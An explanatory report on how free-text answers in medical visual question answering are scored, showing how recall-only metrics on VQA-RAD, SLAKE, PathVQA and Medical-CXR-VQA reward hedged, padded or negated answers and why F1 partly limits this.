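# Recall-only scoring of free-text answers in medical visual question answering

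## Free-text answers about medical images and how they are marked

In medical visual question answering (medical VQA), a computer model answers a question, asked in ordinary language, about a medical image such as an X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, or a microscope slide. *SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) lists the hoped-for uses as a second opinion for doctors, health information for patients, and training for students. Evaluators measure how well a model does by comparing its answers with reference answers that clinicians wrote or software extracted from medical texts. Many evaluators use recall-only scoring, which gives credit for reference content that appears in an answer and deducts nothing for any other claims in the answer.

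A closed question allows only a small set of answers, usually yes or no. For example, "Is the heart enlarged?" is asked about a chest X-ray and has the reference answer "yes". An open question leaves the wording to the model. "What are the hyperdense lesions noted at the edges of the aorta?" asks about bright spots along the body's main artery, and its reference answer is "calcified atherosclerosis". Both questions come from VQA-RAD, the oldest of four datasets relevant to this report.

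### Four datasets and their reference answers

| Dataset | Images | Question–answer pairs | Usual reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (2018) | 315 radiology images | 3,515 | Yes or no, or a word or two |
| PathVQA (2020) | 4,998 pathology images | 32,799 | Yes or no, or a short phrase |
| SLAKE (2021) | 642 radiology images | 14,028, in English and Chinese | A word or short phrase, sometimes several items |
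| Medical-CXR-VQA (2025) | Chest X-rays from 215,547 studies | 780,014 | A list with one or more entries |

*A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-RAD, for which 15 clinical trainees were asked to write questions they would put to a colleague. Each question was supposed to have a single correct answer. The answers are very short, with a median of one word and a mean of 1.6, and about half are "yes" or "no". The count of 3,515 questions includes those the trainees made by filling in templates. The released file has 2,248 entries, the combined number of free-form and rephrased questions.

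The official VQA-RAD split puts many of the same images in both the training and test parts. In *LLaVA-Med*, a paper on a chat model for biomedical images, Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) count 313 images in the training part and 203 in the test part. The dataset has only 315 images, so at least 201 must be in both. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses a different split for this reason, and keeps only the yes/no questions.

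The physicians who supplied SLAKE's questions could pick a candidate question from a template, amend it or write their own. Some questions need medical knowledge that the image doesn't show, such as the function of an organ. The *SLAKE* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a benchmarking tool, describes the expected output as a single word or short phrase, though some reference answers have several items ("Lung, Spinal Cord"). *Bridging the Semantic Gaps* (2025) gives typical question-answer pairs from medical VQA datasets, including "Where is the liver?" with the reference answer "Lower Left" and a question about the weighting of an MRI scan with the reference answer "T1".

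The PathVQA dataset is built from captions in two pathology textbooks and an online image library. In *PATHVQA*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wrote software to turn the captions into questions, which they then checked by hand. A caption saying that the end of a long bone is expanded near the epiphysis (the bone's rounded end) became "What is expanded in the region of epiphysis?" The reference answer is whatever phrase the software cut out of the caption. Half of the questions are yes/no, and answers across the whole dataset average 2.5 words.

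Medical-CXR-VQA is by far the largest of these datasets. To build it, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Medical-CXR-VQA dataset*, fine-tuned a language model to extract findings, with their location, type and severity, from the written reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public archive of chest X-rays. They then used templates to produce six kinds of question: abnormality, presence, location, type, level and view. The dataset stores every answer as a list, so a question about abnormalities can have both "atelectasis" (partial collapse of a lung) and "opacity" as reference labels. Two radiologists reviewed 100 extracted records and found no errors in the diseases or their attributes in 77% of them. Two verifiers accepted 474 of 500 finished question–answer pairs (94.8%).

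### From choosing an answer to writing one

Most early systems picked an answer from a list rather than writing one, much as an image classifier picks a label. Their developers compiled the list from the distinct answers in the training questions. Liu and colleagues built SLAKE to suit this convention, making sure that every test answer also occurred in the training set. *Interpretable Medical Image Visual Question Answering via Multi-Modal Relationship Graph Learning* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a forerunner of Medical-CXR-VQA. Hu, Gu and colleagues filtered out some rare answers, which left 169 for the model to choose from.

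Marking is simple in that setting because the model's choice and the reference both come from the same list. Exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, works well enough. However, as Li and colleagues point out, the test answers in these datasets almost always appear in the training data, so a high score may overstate how well a model would handle new questions.

LLaVA-Med writes its own sentences instead of choosing from the list. *AMANDA* (2025) does the same, on the grounds that unconstrained answers are closer to real open questions, even if they are harder to get right. In one example, Li and colleagues asked LLaVA-Med, in Chinese, which imaging method had produced a picture from SLAKE. The model replied that it was an abdominal CT scan, explained what such a scan is, and added that this one came from the portal phase, a stage after contrast material is injected. The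 researchers treated the reply as correct, but exact match gives it zero against a reference of "CT".

Much smaller differences have the same effect. EvalScope warns that its exact-match scoring of SLAKE rejects "T2-weighted" when the reference answer is "T2", and "Right Side" when it is "Right". EvalScope asks models to put a short final answer on a separate line, which helps with long replies but not with synonyms.

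In He and colleagues' PathVQA experiments, the best model scored 2.9% on open questions by exact match and 24.0% by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference and is defined below. F1 also gives partial credit to wrong answers, such as "left ventricle" when the reference is "right ventricle", so the gap doesn't consist entirely of correct answers that exact match rejected. The model did poorly on both measures, but exact match barely distinguishes near misses from nonsense.

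Even replies to closed questions need some interpretation when the model answers in sentences. *AMANDA* takes the first yes/no-type word in the reply as the model's answer, rather than searching the whole reply for the reference word. With that kind of search, a reply containing both "yes" and "no" could be marked correct whichever answer was right.

For open questions, evaluators have not settled on one replacement. Li and colleagues used the share of reference words that appear in the answer. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports word-level F1. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) reports a word-overlap score, a similarity score from a language model and a recall score. *ClinFusion* (2026) uses an LLM judge, a language model instructed to mark the answer given the question and the reference.

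### Precision, recall and F1

Of these measures, at least the ones that count matches use three quantities. The reference can be treated as a set of items and the answer as a set of claims.

- A true positive (TP) is a reference item that the answer contains.
- A false negative (FN) is a reference item that the answer leaves out.
- A false positive (FP) is a claim in the answer that the reference does not contain.

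The items can be single words, as in the PathVQA experiments, or whole findings. In *CCD*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) count findings on Medical-CXR-VQA. They count a reference label as a true positive if it appears in the generated text and as a false negative if it doesn't.

Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports. Recall is the share of the reference that appears in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low.

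Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose the question is "What abnormalities are seen in the image?" and the reference lists cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and atelectasis. The model answers, "The heart is enlarged and there is a pleural effusion, with signs of edema and pneumonia." This answer includes two of the three reference findings, misses atelectasis, and adds two findings that are not in the reference (false positives). Precision is 2/4, or 50%, recall is 2/3, or 67%, and F1 is 4/7, or 57%. Without the two extra findings, precision would be 100% and F1 would be 80%, but recall would still be 67% because it doesn't count false positives.

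The same calculation can measure agreement between two people's answers. Lau and colleagues had pairs of trainees answer the same VQA-RAD questions and found a mean F1 of 0.85, with a range of 0.78 to 0.95. We should therefore not expect a perfect score from a model marked against one trainee's answers, even if it is as good as the other trainee.

All three formulas leave out a fourth quantity, the true negative, which is a finding that is absent from the reference and that the answer correctly omits. True negatives are easy to count on a fixed checklist. MIMIC-CXR comes with 14 standard labels for each study, and all five findings in the example are among them, so the other nine would be true negatives. Accuracy over the checklist would then be 11 out of 14, or 79%, which seems high for an answer that got half its claims wrong.

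Free-text answers don't come from a fixed list. He and colleagues put the number of possible answers to an open question on the order of V^L, where V is the size of the vocabulary and L is the length of the answer. The 2,200-word vocabulary in their experiments allows 4.84 million two-word strings, and a model that answers "CT" correctly avoids nearly all of them. Evaluators of free text rarely define true negatives because counting each avoided string as one would put any measure that used them close to 100% for every model. However, Medical-CXR-VQA records which diseases the extraction found to be absent in each study, so a limited count of true negatives would be possible there.

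### False positives and hallucinations

A false positive is a mismatch between the answer and the reference, while a hallucination is a claim that the image or the medical evidence does not support. Medical evidence matters for questions like SLAKE's on causes and treatments, where the image alone cannot show whether an answer is true. Zhang and colleagues describe medical hallucinations as output that looks clinically plausible but lacks support in the image or strays from the diagnostic purpose. Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) add in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* that metrics based only on surface wording may miss such statements.

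False positives and hallucinations often coincide, but a claim can be either one without being the other. If the patient in the example has no pneumonia, then "pneumonia" is both. LLaVA-Med's remark about the portal phase is a false positive against the reference "CT" because the reference doesn't mention the phase, but a radiologist looking at the scan might well agree with the remark. References are often incomplete, so a true claim can be missing from them.

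A hallucination can also count as a true positive if the reference contains the same error. Hu and colleagues warn that some errors in Medical-CXR-VQA are hallucinations by the language model that extracted the references, such as a location or severity attached to the wrong finding. A count of false positives is therefore only an estimate of the number of hallucinations, and its accuracy depends on the reference.

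### How the VQA-RAD team marked by hand

Automatic marking was already a problem before models wrote in sentences. When Lau and colleagues tested existing systems on VQA-RAD in 2018, they read and scored the answers themselves. The test set had 300 free-form questions and 151 paraphrases of them.

An answer earned a full point if it matched the reference exactly or answered the question appropriately. For "where is the lesion?", both "right lung" and "right upper lobe" were correct, because the question does not specify a level of detail. An answer that gave part of what the question required earned half a point. For "which lobe is the lesion in?", "right lung" earned half a point because the reference was "right upper lobe". Since the same answer could earn different marks depending on the question, comparing answers with the reference alone cannot reproduce this marking.

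They also computed BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many words and word sequences two texts share and penalises differences in length. Its scores disagreed badly with the hand marks. On the closed questions, a baseline that answered "no" every time had the highest BLEU score, 0.832, but an accuracy of only 48.9% when marked by hand. The most accurate system, at 60.6%, had a BLEU score of 0.168. On the open questions, a model trained only on non-medical images had the highest BLEU score. It answered many of the questions with "face", "clock" or "banana", and its hand-marked accuracy was close to zero. The team concluded that BLEU was not useful for medical VQA, where clinicians can phrase one answer in many ways, and called for better metrics.

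The half-point rule covers answers that fall short of the reference but not those that go beyond it. This hardly mattered in 2018, since the sample outputs the team printed are only a word or two long.

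## How reference words and findings are matched to an answer

Lau and colleagues read every answer by hand for VQA-RAD, which is practical for a few hundred questions. The official test split of Medical-CXR-VQA has 78,124 questions, so evaluators use a program to mark the answers. It can search each answer for the words of the reference answer (token recall) or for the findings on a reference list (label recall). These two forms of recall-only scoring can give the same answer very different marks, and both can give full marks to an answer that contradicts the reference.

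### Token recall

For open questions, Li and colleagues measured the proportion of reference tokens that appear in LLaVA-Med's answer. A token can be a fragment of a word, but in this kind of scoring it is normally a whole word. The calculation usually goes like this:

1. Put the reference and the answer into a common form, for example by changing capitals to lower case and removing punctuation.
2. Split both texts into words.
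3. Count the reference words that also occur in the answer.
4. Divide that count by the number of words in the reference.

A VQA-RAD question about bright spots along the aorta has the reference answer "calcified atherosclerosis". If a model answers, "These are calcified plaques in the wall of the aorta," the answer contains "calcified" but not "atherosclerosis", so token recall is 50%. The other nine words don't affect the score, whether or not they are true.

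Li and colleagues' one-sentence definition covers only steps 3 and 4. Anyone repeating the measurement has to settle the remaining details, which can change the result. For example, LLaVA-Med's reply about the SLAKE scan described the image as an "abdominal computed tomography (CT) scan". If a program splits the text at spaces and keeps the punctuation, it will produce "(CT)", which doesn't match "CT", and recall will be zero. If it removes the brackets first, recall will be 100%.

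Repeated words are another such detail. Suppose the reference is "left lung, right lung" and the answer is "left lung".

- If each distinct word counts once, the answer has two of three words (67%).
- If the program checks each of the four reference words in turn, "lung" earns credit twice and the answer gets three of four (75%).
- If each word in the answer can match only one word in the reference, the answer gets two of four (50%).

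All three fit the definition.

After fine-tuning on each dataset, the version of LLaVA-Med built from the general-purpose model LLaVA had an open-question recall of 61.5% on VQA-RAD, 83.1% on SLAKE and 38.0% on PathVQA. The table of results has a separate column for the open-question scores of earlier systems, which chose their answers from a list. The columns are not directly comparable. Recall is more lenient because it gives partial credit, whereas a choice from a list is either right or wrong. But LLaVA-Med had a harder task, as Li and colleagues point out, because it had no list of candidate answers. It is hard to tell from the table which difference matters more.

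### Label recall

Zhang and colleagues described their version of label recall in September 2025, in the paper on CCD, a method for reducing hallucination. The paper appeared in Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. To score free-text answers against the lists of findings in Medical-CXR-VQA, they check only whether the answer mentions each reference label. They add up the true positives and false negatives over all the questions and calculate recall from the totals.

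The reference list "atelectasis, opacity" and the output "There is evidence of opacity in the left lung" illustrate the two formats. The output has one true positive (opacity) and one false negative (atelectasis), so its recall is 50%. The words "in the left lung" don't affect recall, so the answer would get the same score if the opacity were in the right lung.

Zhang and colleagues do not mark an answer down for extra claims ("False positives are not penalised"), and they give two reasons. They consider it "inherently difficult" to tell which of the extra findings in a written answer are hallucinations. They also write that the rule fits the objective of "ensuring that critical findings are not missed".

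The F1 score reported alongside recall adds no information, because the scoring counts no false positives. Precision is therefore 100% for any answer that mentions at least one reference label, and the F1 formula reduces to 2TP / (2TP + FN), which rises and falls with recall.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues use more discriminating measures for a different task, writing the findings section of an X-ray report. One measure, CheXbert F1, relies on a program that labels each of 14 conditions as present, absent or uncertain, so it can distinguish "atelectasis" from "no atelectasis". For question answering, they describe only a check for mentions.

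### Micro- and macro-averaging

Zhang and colleagues add up the counts before dividing, which is called micro-averaging. Macro-averaging computes recall for each label and then takes the mean, so a rare label has as much weight as a common one.

Suppose the reference answers in a test set mention opacity 90 times and pneumothorax 10 times. Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and it can be an emergency. A model's answers include 72 of the opacity mentions and one of the pneumothorax mentions. Micro-averaged recall is 73/100, or 73%. Macro-averaged recall is the mean of 80% and 10%, or 45%.

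Zhang and colleagues prefer micro-averaging because it gives frequent conditions "appropriate weight" and doesn't penalise a model too heavily for rare labels. This is reasonable if the aim is to summarise how much of the reference material a model covers. It fits their clinical reason less well, because a critical finding may well be rare. In the example, the model could miss the last pneumothorax too and lose only one percentage point.

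Evaluators can also average recall over questions instead of labels. Under micro-averaging, a question with four reference labels counts four times as much as a question with one, and with token recall, a question's weight depends on the length of its reference. If a model gets the only word of one reference and two of the eight words of another, its mean recall per question is 62.5%, but its pooled recall is 3/9, or 33%. Li and colleagues don't specify which of the two they used.

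The PathVQA Challenge, a competition on the PathVQA dataset, scores open questions by exact match, macro-averaged F1 and BLEU, and ranks entries by the average of its metrics. Its F1 is a different measure from the F1 in the CCD paper, even apart from the averaging. Ordinary word-level F1 falls when an answer adds words that are not in the reference.

### Whole phrases, keywords and pass marks

Whole-phrase containment is stricter than counting words, because it gives credit only if the complete reference phrase occurs in the answer. If the reference is "right upper lobe", the answer "the lesion is in the right upper lobe" gets full marks. "Left upper lobe" gets nothing, where token recall would give it two thirds. But "the upper lobe of the right lung" also gets nothing, although it means the same thing as the reference. Like the other rules, whole-phrase containment ignores anything else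 in the answer.

In *MC-CoT*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) in effect scored answers by keyword recall. They tested ways of combining a language model with a model that can read images, using only the open questions in VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. Most of the reference answers are single nouns or short phrases, and they reasoned that if the key words appear in a response, the model has concentrated on the essential information. This is a weaker claim than saying the response is correct, because a response can contain the key word and still draw the wrong conclusion.

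Wei and colleagues also concluded that comparing strings was not enough, because one medical concept can have several names. They therefore added an LLM judge, Deepseek-V2, which rated each response from 1 to 4 for how well its concepts overlapped with the reference. They scaled the ratings to a maximum of 100 and called the result accuracy. Accuracy and the string-based score don't always rank systems in the same order.

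*Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the most elaborate matching rule among these evaluations. The study tested whether models answer better when they first locate the relevant part of an image. Its program uses a list of keywords to sort the reference answers into closed and open types, and applies different checks to each type.

For closed questions, the program first uses a custom dictionary to look for direct contradictions, such as "left" against "right", and then compares the answers using a map of synonyms. For open questions, it expands the words with synonyms and measures how much of the reference the answer covers. The coverage threshold is 50% for answers of up to three words and 30% for longer ones. It also penalizes answers that contradict the reference about the side of the body.

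The threshold is naturally read as a pass mark, which would give the percentage a different meaning from Li and colleagues' recall. Chen and colleagues report an open-ended recall of 47.6% for GPT-5.5 on SLAKE. On this reading, GPT-5.5 passed 47.6% of the open questions, and the figure doesn't show what share of the reference words it produced. An answer with one word of a two-word reference would get full credit, while an answer with one word of a four-word reference would get none.

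### One reference, two answers

The earlier chest X-ray example shows how much results can differ between the rules. The reference lists cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and atelectasis. One model answers, "The heart is enlarged and there is a pleural effusion, with signs of edema and pneumonia." Another answers, "There is no cardiomegaly, pleural effusion or atelectasis."

| Matching rule | Answer with two of the three findings | Answer denying all three |
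|---|---|---|
| Whole reference list as one phrase | 0% | 0% |
| Label recall, exact wording | 33% | 100% |
| Token recall | 50% | 100% |
| Label recall with synonyms | 67% | 100% |
| Word overlap with a 30% pass mark | Pass | Pass |

The partly correct answer scores anywhere from zero to a pass, depending on the scoring rule. Exact label matching finds "pleural effusion" but misses "cardiomegaly", because the model wrote "the heart is enlarged". Token recall matches two of the four reference words, "pleural" and "effusion", which is enough to pass if the pass mark is 30%. Adding a synonym list that links an enlarged heart to cardiomegaly raises label recall to 67%, the mark a human reader would give. Leaving edema and pneumonia out of the answer would not change any of these marks.

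The answer that denies all three findings is wrong on every point, but it scores higher than the partly correct answer under three of the rules and ties with it under the other two. It fails the whole-phrase rule only because it has "or" where the reference has a comma.

### Negated findings

The denial gets full marks because each rule checks only for the name of a finding, not for what is said about it. This problem is rare with short answers from a fixed list but common with longer ones, because radiologists normally mention findings that are absent. For example, "There is an opacity in the left lung but no atelectasis" would have 100% recall because it names both labels in Zhang and colleagues' example list, even though it denies atelectasis.

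Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues describe a step for handling negation in these scores. The README for Zhang and colleagues' CCD code recommends a toolkit for evaluating generated reports but describes no scorer for question answering. Taken literally, both definitions give credit for negated mentions. A program could screen for phrases such as "no" and "without evidence of" before looking for labels, but it would also need to work out which findings each phrase applies to, since "no effusion, but atelectasis at the left base" rules out only the effusion.

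Negation is more of a problem when a model routinely lists common findings as absent. If the model wrongly rules out a finding that is in the reference, it gets credit for the mention, while a model that says nothing about the finding gets a false negative, even though both missed it. Negation would matter less if models mentioned absent findings at random, because it would then mostly add noise.

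### Left and right

Token recall treats "left" and "right" like any other words, so an answer that gets the side wrong usually loses only part of the mark. Lau and colleagues' question "which lobe is the lesion in?" has the reference "right upper lobe". "Left upper lobe" matches two of the three words, for a recall of 67%, while "right lung" matches only one, for 33%. The human markers gave "right lung" half a point, but token recall scores it below the answer that names the wrong side.

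The penalty Chen and colleagues use addresses this kind of mistake. A chest X-ray normally shows the patient as if facing the viewer, so the patient's right lung is on the left of the picture. When Chen and colleagues asked models to mark the position of organs, some confused the two sides, an error they call clinically dangerous.

A program that penalised any appearance of "left" to catch answers naming the wrong side would also mark down some good answers. For example, "Opacity in the right lung; the left lung is clear" is a good answer to a question about an opacity on the right.

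With label recall, the reference may omit the side. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the question is where the flattening of the hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle under the lungs) can be seen, and the reference is "hemithorax", meaning one side of the chest. The answers "in the right hemithorax" and "in the left hemithorax" both contain that word, so either would earn the mark.

### Synonyms and answer style

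Matching can also reject a reasonable answer. In the hemithorax example, one output placed the flattening "on the right side of the chest X-ray", which counts as a miss because it doesn't contain the word "hemithorax". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some answers marked incorrect were clinically reasonable but cautious or broadly phrased. They attribute part of CCD's small losses on location and type questions to such answers.

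Simple changes in word form can have the same effect. A program that compares whole words will not match "lungs" to "lung", and one that searches for the string "opacity" will not find it in "opacities". Synonym lists help, but someone has to compile them, and a list that treats related terms as equal can introduce new errors. "Opacity" describes an area on the image, while "pneumonia" is one possible cause. If a list made them interchangeable, an answer would get credit for a diagnosis when the reference contained only the description.

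An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that wording can still greatly affect scores when the scoring program allows for synonyms. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model with public weights, on 7,765 question-answer pairs, 5,972 from SLAKE and the rest from VQA-RAD. Open-ended recall rose from 37.2% to 80.0% on SLAKE but fell from 38.1% to 29.0% on VQA-RAD. They attribute the fall to the model having specialised in SLAKE's answer style.

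That explanation seems plausible because accuracy on VQA-RAD's closed questions hardly changed (66.2% before and 66.6% after), and it would probably have fallen if the model had simply become worse at reading the images. This evidence isn't conclusive, because open questions may need knowledge that yes/no questions don't test. But if the explanation is right, some of the large gain on SLAKE may also come from learning how SLAKE's annotators phrase things.

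### Common words and partial matches

Token recall gives every reference word the same weight. This does little harm when the reference is "CT" or "calcified atherosclerosis", but longer references contain words that could appear in almost any answer. For one VQA-RAD question about what abnormality is seen, the reference is "blind-ending loop of bowel arising from the cecum" (the cecum is the first part of the large intestine). A model could reply, "This is a view of the abdomen from the front." The reply identifies no abnormality, but its token recall is 37.5% because it contains "of", "from" and "the", three of the eight reference words.

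It would also clear a 30% pass mark unless the program ignored common words. Many text-processing programs remove such words before counting, but neither Li and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues mention doing so. Removing them is risky in medicine because standard lists of words to ignore often include "no" and "not".

Words from the question can earn credit in the same way. If the question is "Which lobe is the lesion in?" and the reference answer is "right upper lobe", any answer containing "lobe" gets a third of the marks, even if it doesn't identify which lobe. A scorer could ignore reference words that appear in the question, but when the question offers a choice, such as "Is this a CT or an MRI?", this would remove the answer itself.

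Label recall avoids much of this because the whole label has to appear in the answer, but it still accepts a label inside a longer term with a different meaning. For example, if the reference label is just "effusion", meaning fluid around the lungs, the answer "pericardial effusion", which means fluid around the heart, counts as a match.

A program that searches for characters instead of whole words can find a reference word inside an unrelated one. For example, if the text is converted to lower case first, the reference "CT" matches the "ct" in "fracture".

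The scoring code for *ProbMed* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024), a set of yes/no questions about medical images, carries this risk. When the reference is "no", the code looks for the characters "No" anywhere in the reply, and also accepts a reply that consists only of "no" in any capitalization. "Normal heart size" and "Nodule in the right lung" would therefore count as "no". "There is no fracture" would not, because its "no" is lowercase and isn't the entire reply. The code works as intended for one-word replies but becomes unreliable when a model answers in sentences.

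Chen and colleagues reran an evaluation because some requests to commercial models had failed after the team reached a usage limit. The system had recorded these failures as empty responses, which have zero recall, just like wrong answers. The researchers also state that their matching rules are heuristic and that no one has validated them against human judgement.

Some of these errors raise the score and others lower it, but we have no reason to expect them to cancel out. A model that gives short answers will lose marks for using synonyms and gain little from common words or negated findings, while a model that gives long answers is more likely to include reference words by chance. When two models write differently, the difference in their scores therefore partly reflects writing style.

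### Recall scores in recent work

The practice continued well after the first medical chat models. Chen and colleagues use open-ended recall for GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3-Flash, and *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) includes a recall score among its measures. Zhang and colleagues applied label recall to LLaVA-Med 1.5 two years after Li and colleagues introduced the original LLaVA-Med and scored it with token recall.

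Figures that share a name are less comparable than they look. Chen and colleagues include LLaVA-Med's 83.1% on SLAKE in the same table as their own results, but they put it in a separate block and warn that the systems there were scored differently. They also follow a convention that treats questions with one-word or yes/no answers as closed, whereas Li and colleagues treat those with one-word answers as open. A question with the reference "CT" could therefore count toward accuracy in one paper and recall in the other.

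Even the number of questions can differ between papers. Li and colleagues count 179 open questions in VQA-RAD's test set and 770 in its training set. Wei and colleagues report using 949 open questions from VQA-RAD, the sum of the two. This need not give their system an unfair advantage, since they did not train it on the dataset, but its recall on VQA-RAD and LLaVA-Med's were measured on substantially different sets of questions.

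## What the score rewards when extra claims cost nothing

Extra claims can raise a recall-only score but never lower it, even if the matching is perfect. Imperfect matching is a separate problem that can move the score in either direction. To set that problem aside, suppose that a program recognises every finding an answer asserts, whatever the wording, and gives no credit for findings the answer denies.

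### An extra claim never lowers recall

Recall is TP/N, where N is the number of findings in the reference and TP is the number of those findings that the model's answer names. The answer can't change N, so an added claim raises recall by 1/N if it matches a reference finding not yet named, and otherwise leaves recall unchanged.

When the claim has probability p of being a new match, the expected gain is

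p × 1/N + (1 − p) × 0 = p/N

Adding a claim raises expected recall whenever its probability p of being right is above zero. With two findings in the reference, a claim with a 1% chance of being right raises expected recall by half a percentage point. Expected recall is therefore highest when the answer names every finding that has any chance of being in the reference.

Pooling recall over a whole test set makes N larger and each gain smaller, but it never turns a gain into a loss. A pass mark doesn't penalise extra words either, because they can lift an answer over the threshold but can't drop it below. Chen and colleagues' rule is a partial exception because it penalises answers that contradict the reference about the side of the body.

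Recall-only scoring can favor answers with more claims even when the model has no information about the scoring rule, because developers compare prompts, settings and versions of a model by their scores. If one version makes more claims than another, the comparison counts all of its extra matches and none of its extra mistakes.

### Twelve possible findings, two in the reference

Suppose a question about a chest X-ray has 12 possible findings: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema, emphysema, fibrosis, fracture, hernia, nodule, pleural effusion, pneumonia and pneumothorax. The reference answer lists two, atelectasis and pleural effusion.

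| Findings named in the answer | True positives | False positives | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Atelectasis and pleural effusion | 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Atelectasis, pneumonia or edema | 1 | 2 | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| All 12 | 2 | 10 | 100% | 17% | 29% |

The answer that names all 12 findings has the same recall as the perfect answer and twice the recall of the answer that names one finding correctly. Yet 10 of the 12 claims in the full list are false positives. The list is also the same for every patient, so a program could print it without processing the image.

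Shorter lists of guesses also score in proportion to their length. A model that picks k of the 12 findings at random has an expected recall of k/12. Six random findings have an expected recall of 50%, the same as the careful answer "atelectasis", but on average five of the six are wrong. Expected precision is 17% however many findings the model picks, so recall rises only because the model makes more claims.

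### Hedged answers

When the reference answer is "atelectasis", the answer "atelectasis, pneumonia or edema" gets the same recall as "atelectasis" alone. A hedged answer like this never scores below any of the alternatives it contains, so choosing one of them cannot raise a model's score.

The effect is larger when the reference has only one finding. Suppose the image makes atelectasis 40% likely, pneumonia 35% and edema 25%, and exactly one of them is present. A model that names only atelectasis has an expected recall of 40%, while a model that names all three always gets 100%, even though a doctor who reads its answer still doesn't know which one is present.

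Radiologists also hedge, often for good reasons, and a short list of possible diagnoses can be more useful than a confident guess. But recall gives no more credit for a list that the evidence supports than for one that a model produces by default. Even if the image had made atelectasis 99% likely, naming all three would still have been the safest way to get full marks.

Hedging also works on questions that offer a choice. If the question is whether a scan is a CT or an MRI and the reference is "CT", the answer "CT or MRI" has a token recall of 100%, even though it only repeats the two options.

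### Long descriptions

With token recall, an answer doesn't even have to contain the right claim. It only needs the right words somewhere, and a long answer has more chances to include them. Take Lau and colleagues' question "which lobe is the lesion in?", with the reference "right upper lobe", and this answer:

"This frontal chest X-ray shows a well expanded right lung, a heart of normal size and no collapsed lobe. The upper abdomen is unremarkable."

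The answer contains "right", "upper" and "lobe", so its token recall is 100%, but it doesn't mention a lesion. Only three of its 24 words match, so its word-level precision is 12.5% and its F1 is 22%. The short answer "right lung" does name the correct side, but its token recall is 33%.

A longer answer is more likely to contain a given word by chance. Suppose that "right" makes up 2% of the words in descriptions of chest X-rays and that each word is an independent draw. The probability that an answer of L words contains "right" at least once is then 1 − 0.98^L, which is 6% for three words and 87% for 100 words. Words in real text aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

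How likely a long answer is to match by chance depends on the reference answer. A long description of a chest X-ray will probably contain "right" or "lung", but probably won't contain "calcified atherosclerosis" unless something in the image prompts it. Padding therefore helps most on questions about sides, organs and common findings.

### What an extra claim costs under F1

Ordinary F1 puts a price on extra claims. Let C be the number of claims in the answer, which equals TP + FP. Since N equals TP + FN, F1 is 2TP/(C + N). One more claim raises C by one and raises the expected number of true positives by p, so it pays only if

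2(TP + p) / (C + N + 1) > 2TP / (C + N)

which simplifies to p > TP/(C + N) = F1/2

Adding a claim therefore raises expected F1 only if its probability of being a new match is more than half the current F1. If a model has correctly named atelectasis in the 12-finding example, its F1 is 67%, so a second claim must have more than a 33% chance of being a new match. A random pick from the other 11 findings has a 9% chance. Adding it would lower expected F1 from 67% to 55% but raise expected recall from 50% to 55%.

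Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a version of this result for classifiers, programs that assign labels to items. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, accepting each label whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1 maximises F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same threshold by differentiating the F1 formula. It also covers a measure proportional to precision times recall, for which the threshold is half the precision.

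The question with three possible findings shows how the threshold affects hedging. In the confident case below, the probabilities of atelectasis, pneumonia and edema are 80%, 15% and 5%. In the unsure case they are 40%, 35% and 25%, as before.

| Answer | Expected recall, confident | Expected F1, confident | Expected recall, unsure | Expected F1, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
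| Atelectasis or pneumonia | 95% | 63% | 75% | 50% |
| Atelectasis, pneumonia or edema | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Under F1, the confident model should give only its top answer, and the unsure model should add its second. Adding an answer raises expected F1 only if the answer's probability is more than half the current expected F1. The unsure model's second answer has a 35% chance of being correct, which is more than half of 40%, so adding it raises expected F1 to 50%. Its third has a 25% chance, exactly half of 50%, so adding it makes no difference. Under recall, both models should list every alternative.

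F1 is still fairly lenient toward extra claims. When F1 is pooled over a test set, an extra claim raises it on average if the claim's chance of being right is more than half the model's F1. Lipton and colleagues point out that this threshold can never be above 50%, because F1 can't be above 100%. The threshold is lowest for the weakest models, so a model with an F1 of 20% gains on average from any claim with more than a 10% chance of being right. The same claim can therefore raise one model's score and lower another's, depending on how well each does on the rest of the test.

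Lipton and colleagues proved that naming everything also maximises expected F1 when a classifier has no information and gives every item the same probability. In the 12-finding example, random guessing has an expected F1 of 11% when naming one finding, 25% when naming six and 29% when naming all 12.

They warn about this in a case study of Medline, a database of biomedical articles indexed with a vocabulary of 26,853 subject labels. If a classifier loses the information it needs to recognise rare labels, maximising macro-averaged F1 makes it assign those labels often, which they call "far from desirable".

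So F1 limits how much guessing can raise a score, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. An answer that names all 12 findings scores 29% under F1, while the correct answer scores 100%. Under recall-only scoring, both score 100%.

### F1 without the false positives

These properties of F1 depend on counting false positives, and the F1 score that Zhang and colleagues report on Medical-CXR-VQA leaves them out. Dividing the top and bottom of what remains of the formula by N shows that the score is recall on another scale:

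F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN) = 2R / (1 + R)

where R is recall.

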